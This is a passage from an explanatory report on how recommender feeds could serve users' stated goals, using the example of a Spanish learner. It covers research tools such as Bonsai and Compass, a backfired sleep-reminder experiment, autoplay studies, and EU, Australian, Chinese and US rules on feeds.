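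Zhao and colleagues also built a recommender to make people return within a week. It didn't significantly change how often they came back. Its average satisfaction score, 2.62, was the lowest of the six recommenders, although not significantly below that of the rating-based one. The researchers suspect that their model was too simple and needed more information about why people return.

### How a goal term can go wrong

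Even a well-chosen question gives biased results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If the learner is tired and annoyed with herself at half past eleven, she will probably swipe past the survey. Companies can give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, but this corrects only for differences the companies can observe.

Companies may also judge a correction by the behaviour they already tracked. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) proposes a way to reduce bias in satisfaction data and describes a week-long test on a short-video platform. It reports gains in every "user satisfaction" metric, but these were retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, not questionnaire answers.

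Goals also go out of date. The podcast app asked only at sign-up, which was fine for four weeks. If the learner gave up Spanish in March, a term based on her January answer would keep ranking lessons higher. The company could let the weight w fade until she renewed the goal. If w started at 2 and halved every 30 days, it would fall below 1.2 after about 22 days, and football would rank first again. A slower fade would protect the goal for longer, but it would also keep promoting lessons for longer after she had abandoned it.

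Once predicted answers affect the ranking, video creators have a reason to raise them. A creator could put Spanish captions on a football clip and call it "Learn Spanish with the Cup Final". If that raised the clip's predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.5, its score at w = 2 would be 3.5, above the real lesson's 3.1. Surveying a random sample of viewers makes it harder for an organised group to flood the system with favourable answers, but the captions could still make the model's prediction too high, and perhaps mislead some viewers.

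The company could protect against this by checking a result that isn't part of the score, such as whether learners finish a course. A specific measure is also more likely to detect a change than a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform found it possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but quite difficult to improve their general well-being.

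To help the learner stop at eleven, the company would have to ask her about the whole session. Some platforms already survey people about their previous session when they next open the app. An app could ask then whether she had stopped when she meant to, and learn to predict her answer for a whole evening. But lowering every video's score equally at eleven would leave the order unchanged, so the app would have to do something other than rank.

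Finally, a company may reject a useful change because usage falls at first. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. At that point, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos might have looked like a mistake, and Facebook's removal of quality terms might have looked like an improvement.

### Advertising and subscriptions

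How much a temporary loss of use matters to a company depends on how it earns money. A service that sells advertising earns more when the learner sees more adverts, so it loses some revenue when she spends an evening on irregular verbs. A subscription service gets the same fee whether she watches for ten minutes or two hours, as long as she keeps paying.

In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommending by ideal preference lowered the share of people who chose to read the article by 23% but raised the amount they said they would pay by 19%. If both results held on a real service, an advertising business could lose money from the change while a subscription business gained. But nobody in the experiment actually paid, and people often overstate what they would pay. Khambatta and colleagues think companies may need outside incentives to make such a change, and suggest that policymakers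 start by encouraging more transparency and user control.

A company funded by advertising still has reason to care what people value, because it also loses money if users eventually leave, as the two-year result at Facebook suggests. Meta has built survey answers into its ranking without charging for Reels. But in the published tests at Meta and Kuaishou, engagement rose along with satisfaction, so neither company had to choose between them. It would be much harder for a company to adopt a change that made people happier but led them to watch 10% less.

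Some people argue that subscriptions already solve the problem. If customers are free to leave but keep paying, the service must be giving them something they want, so a company that tries to keep them will serve their interests without having to ask about their goals. This is a good reason to expect subscription services to face less pressure to maximise watch time. The argument also leaves people to judge for themselves what a service is worth, including those who pay for Netflix to relax.

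But a monthly payment is for the whole service. The learner may keep paying for a video service because she loves its films, even though its recommendations keep her up too late. The company can't tell from her payment which recommendations she regrets. To choose between two versions of a ranking, it needs something it can measure sooner and more often, and it may well use viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues, for example, judged Netflix's recommender by the chance that someone watches anything on a given day.

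Cancellations are ambiguous too. If a service starts recommending what subscribers say they want and more of them leave, they may have found that they didn't want documentaries and language courses after all, which would count against their stated preferences. Or they may have got what they came for, as the learner would if she could now follow a Spanish film without subtitles. The company loses the same fee either way, so even a subscription business has little financial reason to help her learn enough to stop needing it.

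## Tools that keep a user's goals beside the feed

A company may have little reason to help the Spanish learner rely on it less, but other people can build tools for her. Researchers have built several that use a person's own description of what they want. Some create a new feed from it, and others change a feed that a platform has already ranked.

### Building a feed from a description

El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, which creates feeds for Bluesky, a social network whose open protocol lets outsiders make feeds for its users. They call a feed intentional if people shape it by stating their goals, and emergent if software shapes it by observing their behaviour. TikTok's "For You" feed is emergent. Twitter's old newest-first feed was intentional, since people chose which accounts to follow, but it ordered posts by the same rule for everybody. Bonsai's feeds are both intentional and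 personalised.

The learner would begin by describing the feed she wants, perhaps as "Spanish for beginners, and no football". Bonsai then works in four steps:

1. A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and searches, and lists topics to include or limit. She can edit all of these.
2. The software collects up to 100 posts per source from the past 96 hours, then looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
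3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her preferences. The software removes posts that score 0.
4. The software orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity. She chooses how much each one counts from four presets.

The last step uses a weighted Borda count, which gives each post points for its place in each of the three orderings. Suppose three posts are left, so first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The ordering she cares about most has a weight of 0.6, and the other two have 0.2 each.

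| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Score if relevance counts most | Score if popularity counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on irregular verbs | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | **2.6** | 2.2 |
| Widely shared video of Madrid | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 2.0 | **2.4** |
| Another beginner's question | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Because only rank counts, the Madrid video gains nothing from more likes once it is the most popular. But if the learner gives popularity the most weight, other people's engagement can still put the video above the lesson.

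Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Twenty combined two or more topics, and 15 had instructions to remove or reduce something. One man asked for posts from the accounts he followed "without any US mention". Another participant enjoyed being able to like or repost something without worrying that it would lead to more of the same.

Seven people then checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said another 7% should have been excluded. Bonsai therefore followed instructions fairly well, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better these feeds were than Bluesky's own.

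Participants found it easy to start a feed but harder to improve one. Four put in a lot of effort and thought it was worth it, and five were happy with their first feed after minimal changes. The other six were disappointed and either gave up or built a different feed. One of the six had asked for people who lived nearby, and Bonsai produced a feed even though it had no location data. Participants also struggled to put some preferences into words, such as their sense of humour. They couldn't always tell which source a post had come from, which made it hard to know what to change. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy".

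All but one of the participants were academics, who may be more patient than most people with a tool like this. El Malki and colleagues also acknowledge that running a large language model on every post would be too slow and expensive for a big platform.

In March 2026 Bluesky unveiled a similar tool, Attie, an invitation-only app that builds feeds from plain-language descriptions, according to The Next Web (2026). heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* describes it as an experiment that users are free to ignore. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* that many users were still hostile to it. Some people who would like more control over their feeds may not want a language model to provide it.

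### Changing a feed while someone watches

Most platforms don't let outsiders supply a feed, so *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) changes an existing one, using a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users create preferences to "See More" of something or "Avoid" it, and the extension expands each preference into a short list of the kinds of video covered.

YouTube loads upcoming videos before the user reaches them, so Compass can assess them in advance. A language model describes each video from its title, other text and three still images. Compass turns this description into a vector and compares it with the vectors for the user's preferences. If a video is a borderline match for the learner's Spanish preference, Compass asks whether she wants more like it, and her answer refines the preference. If she dislikes a football clip, Compass may suggest a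 new preference to avoid football. From time to time, it also summarises what she has been watching.

Compass steers YouTube's ranking by imitating a viewer. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. YouTube may respond slowly, so Compass can also insert a matching video when the user swipes. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear.

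The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version in a 10-day study of 15 people. The simpler version also filtered out unwanted videos, and it imitated viewing once for each new "See More" preference. After that, users had to open a separate page to change a preference or adjust the feed again.

| Average per person | Compass (8 people) | Simpler version (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted videos, as a share of the feed | 49.3% | 20.3% |
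| Wanted videos, as a share of watch time | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Chance doesn't easily explain differences this large, even with so few people. They are good evidence that an outside tool can change a live YouTube feed, and that people refine their preferences more when they can do it while watching. One person using the simpler version forgot it was there.

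The sizes of the differences are much less certain. Barua and colleagues assigned people to the two versions alternately, not at random, and the groups differed in their habits. Five of the seven people with the simpler version normally spent at least two hours a day on social media, but none of the eight Compass users did. The gap in wanted videos also shrank by about six percentage points per session, as the simpler version's feeds caught up. Of the Compass group's 92 refinements, 76 involved marking a video as a good or bad example, which only the full version seems to have offered. Without those, the Compass group averaged 2 refinements per person and the other group 0.14.

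The study used a classifier to label videos as "wanted" instead of asking participants to judge them all. In a test on videos that participants had labelled, the classifier found 59% of the relevant ones, and 79% of its matches were correct. It also worked much like the software that Compass used to choose videos, so both could make the same mistakes. If both mistook travel videos about Madrid for Spanish lessons, Compass would add more of them and the study would count that as success.

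The study didn't test whether Compass changes how long people watch. The researchers asked participants to complete up to five 30-minute sessions and not to use YouTube on the same account in between. They didn't measure progress towards any goal outside the feed either. Compass users rated their time as better spent than the other group did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most preferences were about topics, such as football or recipes, and few were about compulsive use or pace.

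### Following goals that change

A tool that stores a user's goals also has to detect when they change. *Agentic Waterfall* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei in which a language model keeps a record of a user's circumstances, preferences and current goals. At each step, the model can search for more content, reorder the feed or update the record, for example by marking a task as finished. If someone who has been comparing cameras buys one and asks how to photograph a football match, the system should stop recommending cameras and find guides to using them.

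The researchers tested this with 50 simulated users and a catalogue of 60,674 real items. In the Behavior Ambiguity test, pairs of users with different goals began by doing exactly the same things and never made a request, so a system could tell them apart only by their later browsing. In the Interactive Revision test, users changed a request, and the researchers compared the recommendations before and after. A language model that knew each user's goal rated the top five recommendations from 0 to 3 for relevance. Each list then received this score:

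**list score = sum of (rating ÷ log₂(position + 1))**

Items placed higher in the list count for more, and a perfect list scores 8.85. Agentic Waterfall averaged 7.20 on ambiguous behaviour and 8.40 on revised requests, compared with 7.03 and 8.04 for the next best system. It also followed 39 of 40 explicit requests for a format, such as articles only, while the next best system followed 34.

The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without browsing data, its score fell from 7.20 to 4.41 on ambiguous behaviour but only from 8.40 to 8.35 on revised requests, where users had already said what they wanted.

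The evidence that the permanent record helped is less clear. When the researchers stopped the system from updating it, the score on ambiguous behaviour fell by 0.95. But the score fell almost as much, by 0.94, when they removed users' requests, even though the users in that test hadn't made any. Luo and colleagues note that the full system carried its record forward between checks while the reduced versions rebuilt theirs each time, which could explain part of both drops.

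The same language model ran the competing systems and judged them, and no real person took part. The simulated users also browsed in pursuit of their goals, so the ambiguity disappeared as a system processed more of their browsing. The ambiguity might remain for the learner, whose football viewing works against her goal.

### When people can't say what they want

Bonsai and Compass work best for people who can describe what they want. Xie and Qi designed Red-Rec for people with "vague intent", who are tired of their feed but can't name an alternative (*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, 2026). All 12 people they interviewed had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what.

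After about 20 posts, Red-Rec offers to describe the feed. The description might show that 75% of the posts are about food and fashion and that the user tends to pause on travel. The user can then click an option, such as more travel, less food or a surprise, and answer at most one more question. Red-Rec replaces 20% to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes, so the feed changes gradually.

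In a laboratory study, 14 people used Red-Rec and 14 used a version with the same language model that responded only when they typed. Red-Rec users looked at posts from 7.4 categories on average during 15 minutes of browsing, compared with 4.1 in the other group. The median Red-Rec user typed nothing, and half the people in the other group hadn't opened the chat after five minutes. The two groups felt about equally in control.

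The study strongly suggests that offering choices gets more people to act than an empty text box does. However, it lasted only one session and used a fixed set of 320 posts, in feeds that the researchers had deliberately made repetitive. Red-Rec bases its suggestions on what people have seen and where they paused, so it might offer the learner tennis or cookery but never Spanish. A tool that had stored her goal could include "More Spanish lessons" among the options.

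### Effort and access

Even people who like the idea of these tools may not keep using them. Compass let users respond with a tap, but they still swiped past 72% of its 506 prompts and gave feedback it could act on for 16%. This may be enough, since a few good answers can improve a preference, but it leaves most of the interpretation to the software.

People also abandon tools that take very little effort to use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that re-ranked Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. Participants had joined a research study and hadn't chosen the new ranking, so people might keep a tool longer if it served their own goals. But anyone who removes the extension goes back to the platform's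 ordinary feed.

Compass works only in a desktop browser, although most people watch short videos on their phones. It also depends on how YouTube loads its videos, and YouTube could change that at any time and stop Compass from working. A platform may also object to such tools. The British developer Louis Barclay made Unfollow Everything, which emptied a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing their friends, groups and pages. He withdrew it in 2021 after Facebook sent him a cease-and-desist letter and banned him for life, Fortune (2024) reports.

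Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a new version but held off because he feared Meta would sue him, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. He asked a US court to declare in advance that the law protected him. A judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet, which made the harm he feared too uncertain, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* (2024) explains. The decision didn't settle whether he could release the tool.

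Companies can legitimately object that Compass's simulated viewing gives videos views and likes that don't come from real people, which could mislead the videos' creators and affect other people's recommendations if many users did it. Platforms could avoid this by cooperating with such tools. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes an agent that takes a person's request to several platforms, then collects and ranks their suggestions. That would suit the learner, who doesn't mind which app her lessons come from, but a platform that earns money by keeping people in its own feed has reason to refuse.

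*AgentRecommender* (2026) lets users build their own recommender without waiting for the platform to act. Earlier tools of this kind needed labels for each item, such as which political party a news story favoured. A language model can make these labels unnecessary, but the tool still needs a way to access the platform's items.

### Goals the software gets wrong

A language model can misread a goal even when the user has stated it clearly. Compass sometimes expanded a broad preference too far, such as by adding sleep and stress management to "lifestyle". In tests, using the preference's name alone identified 75% of the videos people had labelled relevant, while using the expanded list identified only 59%. The proportion of correct matches was about the same. Barua and colleagues kept the lists because users could read and correct them.

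*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an interview meant to prevent such errors. A language model keeps asking until the user has clearly answered or declined each question. It then writes a report of what the user wants, under instructions to include only what they explicitly said. This should stop the model from inventing preferences, but it can't help with questions the user can't answer. For example, a beginner learning a language may not know whether she needs to practise grammar or conversation.

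If Compass mistakes a lesson for football and removes it, the learner won't see it, as with a paused topic. Compass could ask about borderline cases, but it never did so for an "Avoid" preference during the study. The researchers think they probably set the threshold too strictly. A list of recently removed videos would let the learner check for mistakes.

### A better feed and a longer evening

A feed that suits people better may also be harder to leave. In the Red-Rec study, people spent 4.8 seconds on each newly added post and 2.3 seconds on each original one. The system also receives a larger reward when someone clicks on new content, so it learns partly from engagement. In the Compass study, wanted videos made up a larger share of people's watch time than of their feeds, so people spent longer on them than on other videos. Both results could simply mean that people liked what they had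 asked for, and neither study measured whether they stayed longer overall.

Suppose the learner has 90 free minutes. Before Compass, she spent 30 practising Spanish and 60 on her feed, where lessons took up a tenth of the time, or 6 minutes. With Compass, lessons take up half the time, but she enjoys the feed so much that she watches it for all 90 minutes. She now sees 45 minutes of lessons and doesn't practise at all. Her feed is much better by Compass's measure, but whether her Spanish has improved depends on how much she can learn by watching.

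Her tool could deal with this by tracking the whole evening instead of only the feed. Choi (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, describes INA, an assistant that asks people what they intend to do and gently reminds them when they drift. In a three-week trial, 22 people compared it with a simpler reminder and with software that only recorded their activity. INA helped them stay focused and do what they had intended. If the learner told it at nine that she meant to study, it could remind her when she opened the football instead.

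INA has a language model analyse screenshots, application titles and web page addresses. It is the best placed of these tools to protect a goal outside the feed, but it is also the most intrusive, because screenshots can include private messages, bank details and other people's photographs.

Even a short list of goals can reveal sensitive information. Someone might write that they want to drink less or stop reading about an illness. Bonsai and Compass both use OpenAI's models, so a user's descriptions go to outside servers. Compass also reveals "See More" preferences to YouTube, because it searches for the topic and likes videos about it. Platforms already infer such things from behaviour, but a written list is easier to understand if it leaks or someone demands to see it.

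In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue for profiles that people can inspect, revise and carry between services. The learner then wouldn't have to describe her goals to every app, but sharing the whole list with a service would reveal all of them. If the tool stored each goal separately, she could share only her Spanish goal with a video app.

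## Time limits, non-personalised feeds and the law

An app needs less information about the Spanish learner to help her stop at eleven than to help her learn Spanish, because it doesn't have to identify good lessons. It can remind her of the time, close when she reaches a limit, wait for her to press play, or show a feed that isn't based on her history. She can choose some of these measures herself, and some governments now require companies to offer them.

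### What each measure could protect

The measures act on different forms of crowding out.

| Measure | Lost time | Lessons missing from the feed | Forgotten goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Helps if she acts on it | No effect | Helps if it names the goal |
| Time limit | Helps unless she moves to another app | No effect | Little effect |
| No autoplay or endless scroll | Gives her more chances to stop | Little effect | Gives her a moment to remember |
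| Personalisation off | Probably helps, since people tend to use the app less | Depends on what replaces it | Little effect |

A daily time limit doesn't protect a bedtime very well. With a 30-minute limit, the learner couldn't spend her whole evening on clips, but she could still open the app at 10:50 and stay until 11:20. A limit that starts at a set hour would suit that goal better. Either kind may just shift her use to other apps, which is where more than half the time saved went in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

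If she turns personalisation off and the new feed shows accounts she follows, she will see her three Spanish teachers again. If the feed instead shows whatever is popular overall, she may see even less Spanish than before.

Removing endless scroll creates stopping points. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the learner overruns by p/(1 − p) items after she has had enough, where p is how moreish the feed is. Suppose the feed pauses k items after she loses interest, and she uses the pause to decide whether to go on. Her average overrun is then:

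**overrun = p(1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p)**

If a user has a 75% chance of swiping to another item after each one, a pause after five items cuts her average overrun from 3 items to 2.3. If the chance is 90%, the pause cuts it from 9 items to 3.7. Stopping points should therefore help most with the feeds that are hardest to leave, unless she taps "continue" as impulsively as she swipes.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

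In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to get people to go to bed earlier. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, recorded short clips kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses what happened.

The company randomly chose 10% of its registered users as a test group. From 29 April to 6 May, when they used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to every reminder's score, making it more likely to appear in their feeds. The bonus stopped for each person once their feed had included a reminder. Everyone else had the usual ranking, which seldom chose the reminders.

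The researchers compared 100,000 users from the test group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the test group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

The company assigned people at random, and the two groups had behaved alike the week before, so the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. It had no effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or on the time people spent watching live streams, which the bonus didn't cover.

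The size of the effect is more surprising. Only 18.5% of the test group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the group average understates the effect on people who received one. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus, even though the bonus changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app showed them in a day. The researchers withheld the underlying averages for confidentiality, so outsiders can't convert these percentages into minutes of lost sleep.

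### Why the reminders might have backfired

Luo and colleagues think the ranking system learned from people's reactions to the reminders. In their account, it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and seldom showed them any, so it collected few reactions that could have corrected the estimate. When the bonus put a celebrity in front of these users, they watched, and the system began recommending more of what people with that interest tend to like. The researchers call this forced exploration. It resembles the reserved places in the two-topic model, which kept lessons in the feed long enough for the app to detect that the learner's interest had grown.

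In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up about 4.07% of the test group's recommendations, compared with 3.92% of the control group's, a relative increase of 3.9%. The share for anime rose by 2.5% and the share for sports by 1.3%, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment generally gained more. Educational videos kept their share of recommendations, but their share of what people played fell by 0.8%.

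This is good evidence that the feed changed, but it doesn't establish that the system had detected a taste for celebrities. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. The late nights may also have caused part of the change, because the ranking takes the time of day into account and people may want more games and fewer books at 2 a.m. The mix of recommendations could have shifted even if something else had kept users up.

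Habit is another possible explanation. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, changes in use lasted for weeks after the payments that caused them stopped. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of reshaping their feeds. But a new habit of watching at 2 a.m. could both repeat a viewing pattern and reshape the feed.

The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. People became more likely to play what the app recommended in nearly all categories, and the increase wasn't clearly larger in those related to celebrities, which counts against the simplest version of the advertising explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the clips could still have made people feel warmer towards the app in general, although live-stream viewing should then have risen too.

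Their last piece of evidence is weak. They expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

The company could test the explanation by sending reminders to two groups and training the ranking system on only one group's reactions. If late-night use rose equally in both, the system's learning wouldn't be the cause. If it rose only in the group whose reactions the system learned from, the company could solve the problem by leaving reactions to reminders out of the training data.

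The reminders in this experiment were entertaining videos that arrived unrequested after 1 a.m. and were followed immediately by another video, so the experiment doesn't show that bedtime reminders in general keep people awake. An alert that the learner sets for 10:55 and that stops the feed differs in all these ways. The researchers also didn't ask anyone whether they had wanted to go to sleep. Still, a company that tests a reminder should measure use over several weeks and not assume that the message works as intended.

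### Removing autoplay and endless scroll

Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested how two features of TikTok affect people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their actions and the results, in *Am I in Control?*. In a laboratory, 20 people aged 21 to 28 logged in to their own accounts on a tablet. A browser extension could pause every video until the person pressed play, or stop the feed after a fixed number of videos until the person chose to load more.

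Each participant tried four versions in varying orders. The researchers interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes, asked how long the person thought it had lasted, and gave them a questionnaire about agency.

| Version of TikTok | Average sense of agency | Average overestimate of session length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Load more | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Press play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
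| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to press play significantly increased people's sense of agency, but the stopping points alone did not. This is partly to be expected, since people who start every video themselves are making more of the decisions. The time estimates varied so much between people that the differences in the last column are only suggestive.

People overestimated how long they had watched, even though absorbing activities usually make time seem to pass quickly. The researchers suggest that a rapid series of unrelated videos feels busy rather than absorbing. If so, the learner's problem at half past ten may be more that she finds it hard to stop than that she has lost track of time.

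Participants preferred the stopping points, although having to press play gave them a greater sense of control. One said they opened TikTok to "let myself be carried along" and would find it frustrating to start each video. Stopping points might therefore be the better choice for a company that wants people to keep such a setting on. The study can't show whether either change would help people get to bed earlier, because the researchers decided when each session ended.

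### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is binding, and its rules on recommender systems cover adults as well as children. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems. A platform that offers several ways to order a feed must also let users directly access that setting and change it. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

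Neither article makes the non-profiled version the default or gives people a general right to reset their feeds. If the learner lived in Madrid, she could turn off TikTok's personalisation, but she would have to know the option existed and look for it.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, went further in its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback controls with quick and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether a platform is meeting its binding duty to protect minors.

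The Commission has also used the Act against designs it considers addictive. The TikTok Lite app had a programme that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos, and in August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the design of TikTok's main app broke the law, citing endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything, because the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

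The planned Digital Fairness Act could add rules on unfair personalisation, but the Commission was still preparing it in November 2026.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Act requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm and provides for a choice of feed.

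The Australian government described that choice in September, in the Prime Minister's *My feed, My Way*. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users over 16 and let them choose whether they see personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow by default. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but the learner may see recommendations again the next time she opens the app. Under the plan, the app would have to remember her choice.

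No app has to offer this choice yet. The Act lets the communications minister decide which services must provide it and how it should work (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The minister, Anika Wells, has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty. The plan does not specify how a platform orders posts from followed accounts.

Other parts of the law concern design more directly. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The government's September plan would also require services to protect under-18s from addictive features. A court can impose a penalty for breaching the duty of care of up to A$109.2 million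 or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. He and the US ambassador argue that it will lead platforms to censor lawful speech, but this objection concerns the duty of care more than the choice of feed.

Australia already has a stricter rule for people under 16, a minimum age for social media that took effect in December 2025. The Australian Government's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* uses account-based recommender systems and endless feeds to help define which services the rule covers.

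### China and the US states

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect earlier, in March 2022. They require services to give users either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. They also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Like the EU's rules, they leave personalisation on unless the user turns it off.

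Some US states have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s feeds ranked by their personal data unless a parent agrees. The ban starts 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. California passed a similar law in 2024. The technology trade group NetChoice challenged it, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. Rule-making and lawsuits can quickly change what such laws require, so companies may face different requirements in December 2026.

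These state laws make a non-personalised feed the default, but only for minors. They wouldn't help the learner, who is an adult.

### Who should have to press the switch?

An off switch can be worth having even if most people are happy with their recommendations. The learner can't inspect the ranking or negotiate how it works, but she can turn it off. Chanel Contos, whose group Teach Us Consent campaigned for the Australian law, argues that the choice gives individuals back their autonomy. The group is now campaigning for UK law to make recommendations opt-in, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The UK government replied that it was introducing a social media ban for under-16s.

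An option to turn off recommendations does not help people who never use it. Most experts would have preferred Australia to leave recommendations off until a user turned them on, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026). Wells rejected that default in favour of a pop-up that asks users to choose, Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*. She expects plenty of Australians to keep the algorithm. The prompts would reappear from time to time, according to The New Daily (2026).

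The best default depends on what people want and how rarely they change settings. Suppose that, on reflection, 20 out of 100 users would prefer to see only accounts they follow, the other 80 would prefer recommendations, and one person in ten changes a setting without being asked. Then 18 people end up with the wrong feed if recommendations are the default, and 72 do if followed accounts are. But if 60 of the 100 preferred followed accounts, the figures would be 54 and 36, and followed accounts would be the better default. In either case, a pop-up that everyone has to answer could beat both defaults if most people answer it thoughtfully.

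These counts give every mismatch the same weight, though mismatches differ in how bad they are and how easy they are to notice. Someone with a dull feed notices within minutes and has a reason to look for the setting, while someone whose feed keeps her up until midnight may hardly think about settings as she watches. This is a good argument for making the calmer feed the default, even if somewhat fewer than half of users would choose it.

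The main drawback of a non-personalised feed is that it may be worse. The TikTok users who turned personalisation off enjoyed the app less, and the newest-first feeds in the 2020 election experiment contained more untrustworthy material. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, point out that a feed of followed accounts also needs rules about what to include and in what order.

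Those rules have their own biases. If the learner follows three Spanish teachers who each post once a day and ten football accounts that each post ten times a day, a newest-first feed will contain three lessons among 103 daily posts. The football posts crowd out the Spanish lessons even though nobody has profiled her. She could fix this by unfollowing some football accounts, which is easier than retraining a ranking system.

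Ranking can also protect people. Angus and colleagues describe how YouTube, with advice from outside experts, spreads out videos in minors' feeds that are harmless one at a time but may do harm in large numbers, such as make-up videos for girls. A feed ordered only by time would lose that protection. Angus and colleagues would rather regulators looked at what a ranking optimises and whose interests it serves.

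They also object that a choice between two feeds, both designed by the platform, is a poor one. Platforms could let people put their favourite accounts first, name sources they value, or change what the ranking aims for. An expert quoted in Scimex (2026) similarly says that someone might want a few recommendations alongside the accounts they follow, and adds that the Australian draft left room for such options. The learner might choose a feed that shows her teachers first, then twenty recommended clips, and then stops.

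This is a better design than a single switch, but users have to do more. A regulator could require platforms to show the simple choice first and let them offer more detailed choices after it. The timing of the pop-up would also matter. At 10:50 in the evening, the learner will probably tap whichever button gets her to the football fastest, but she might answer differently on a Sunday morning.
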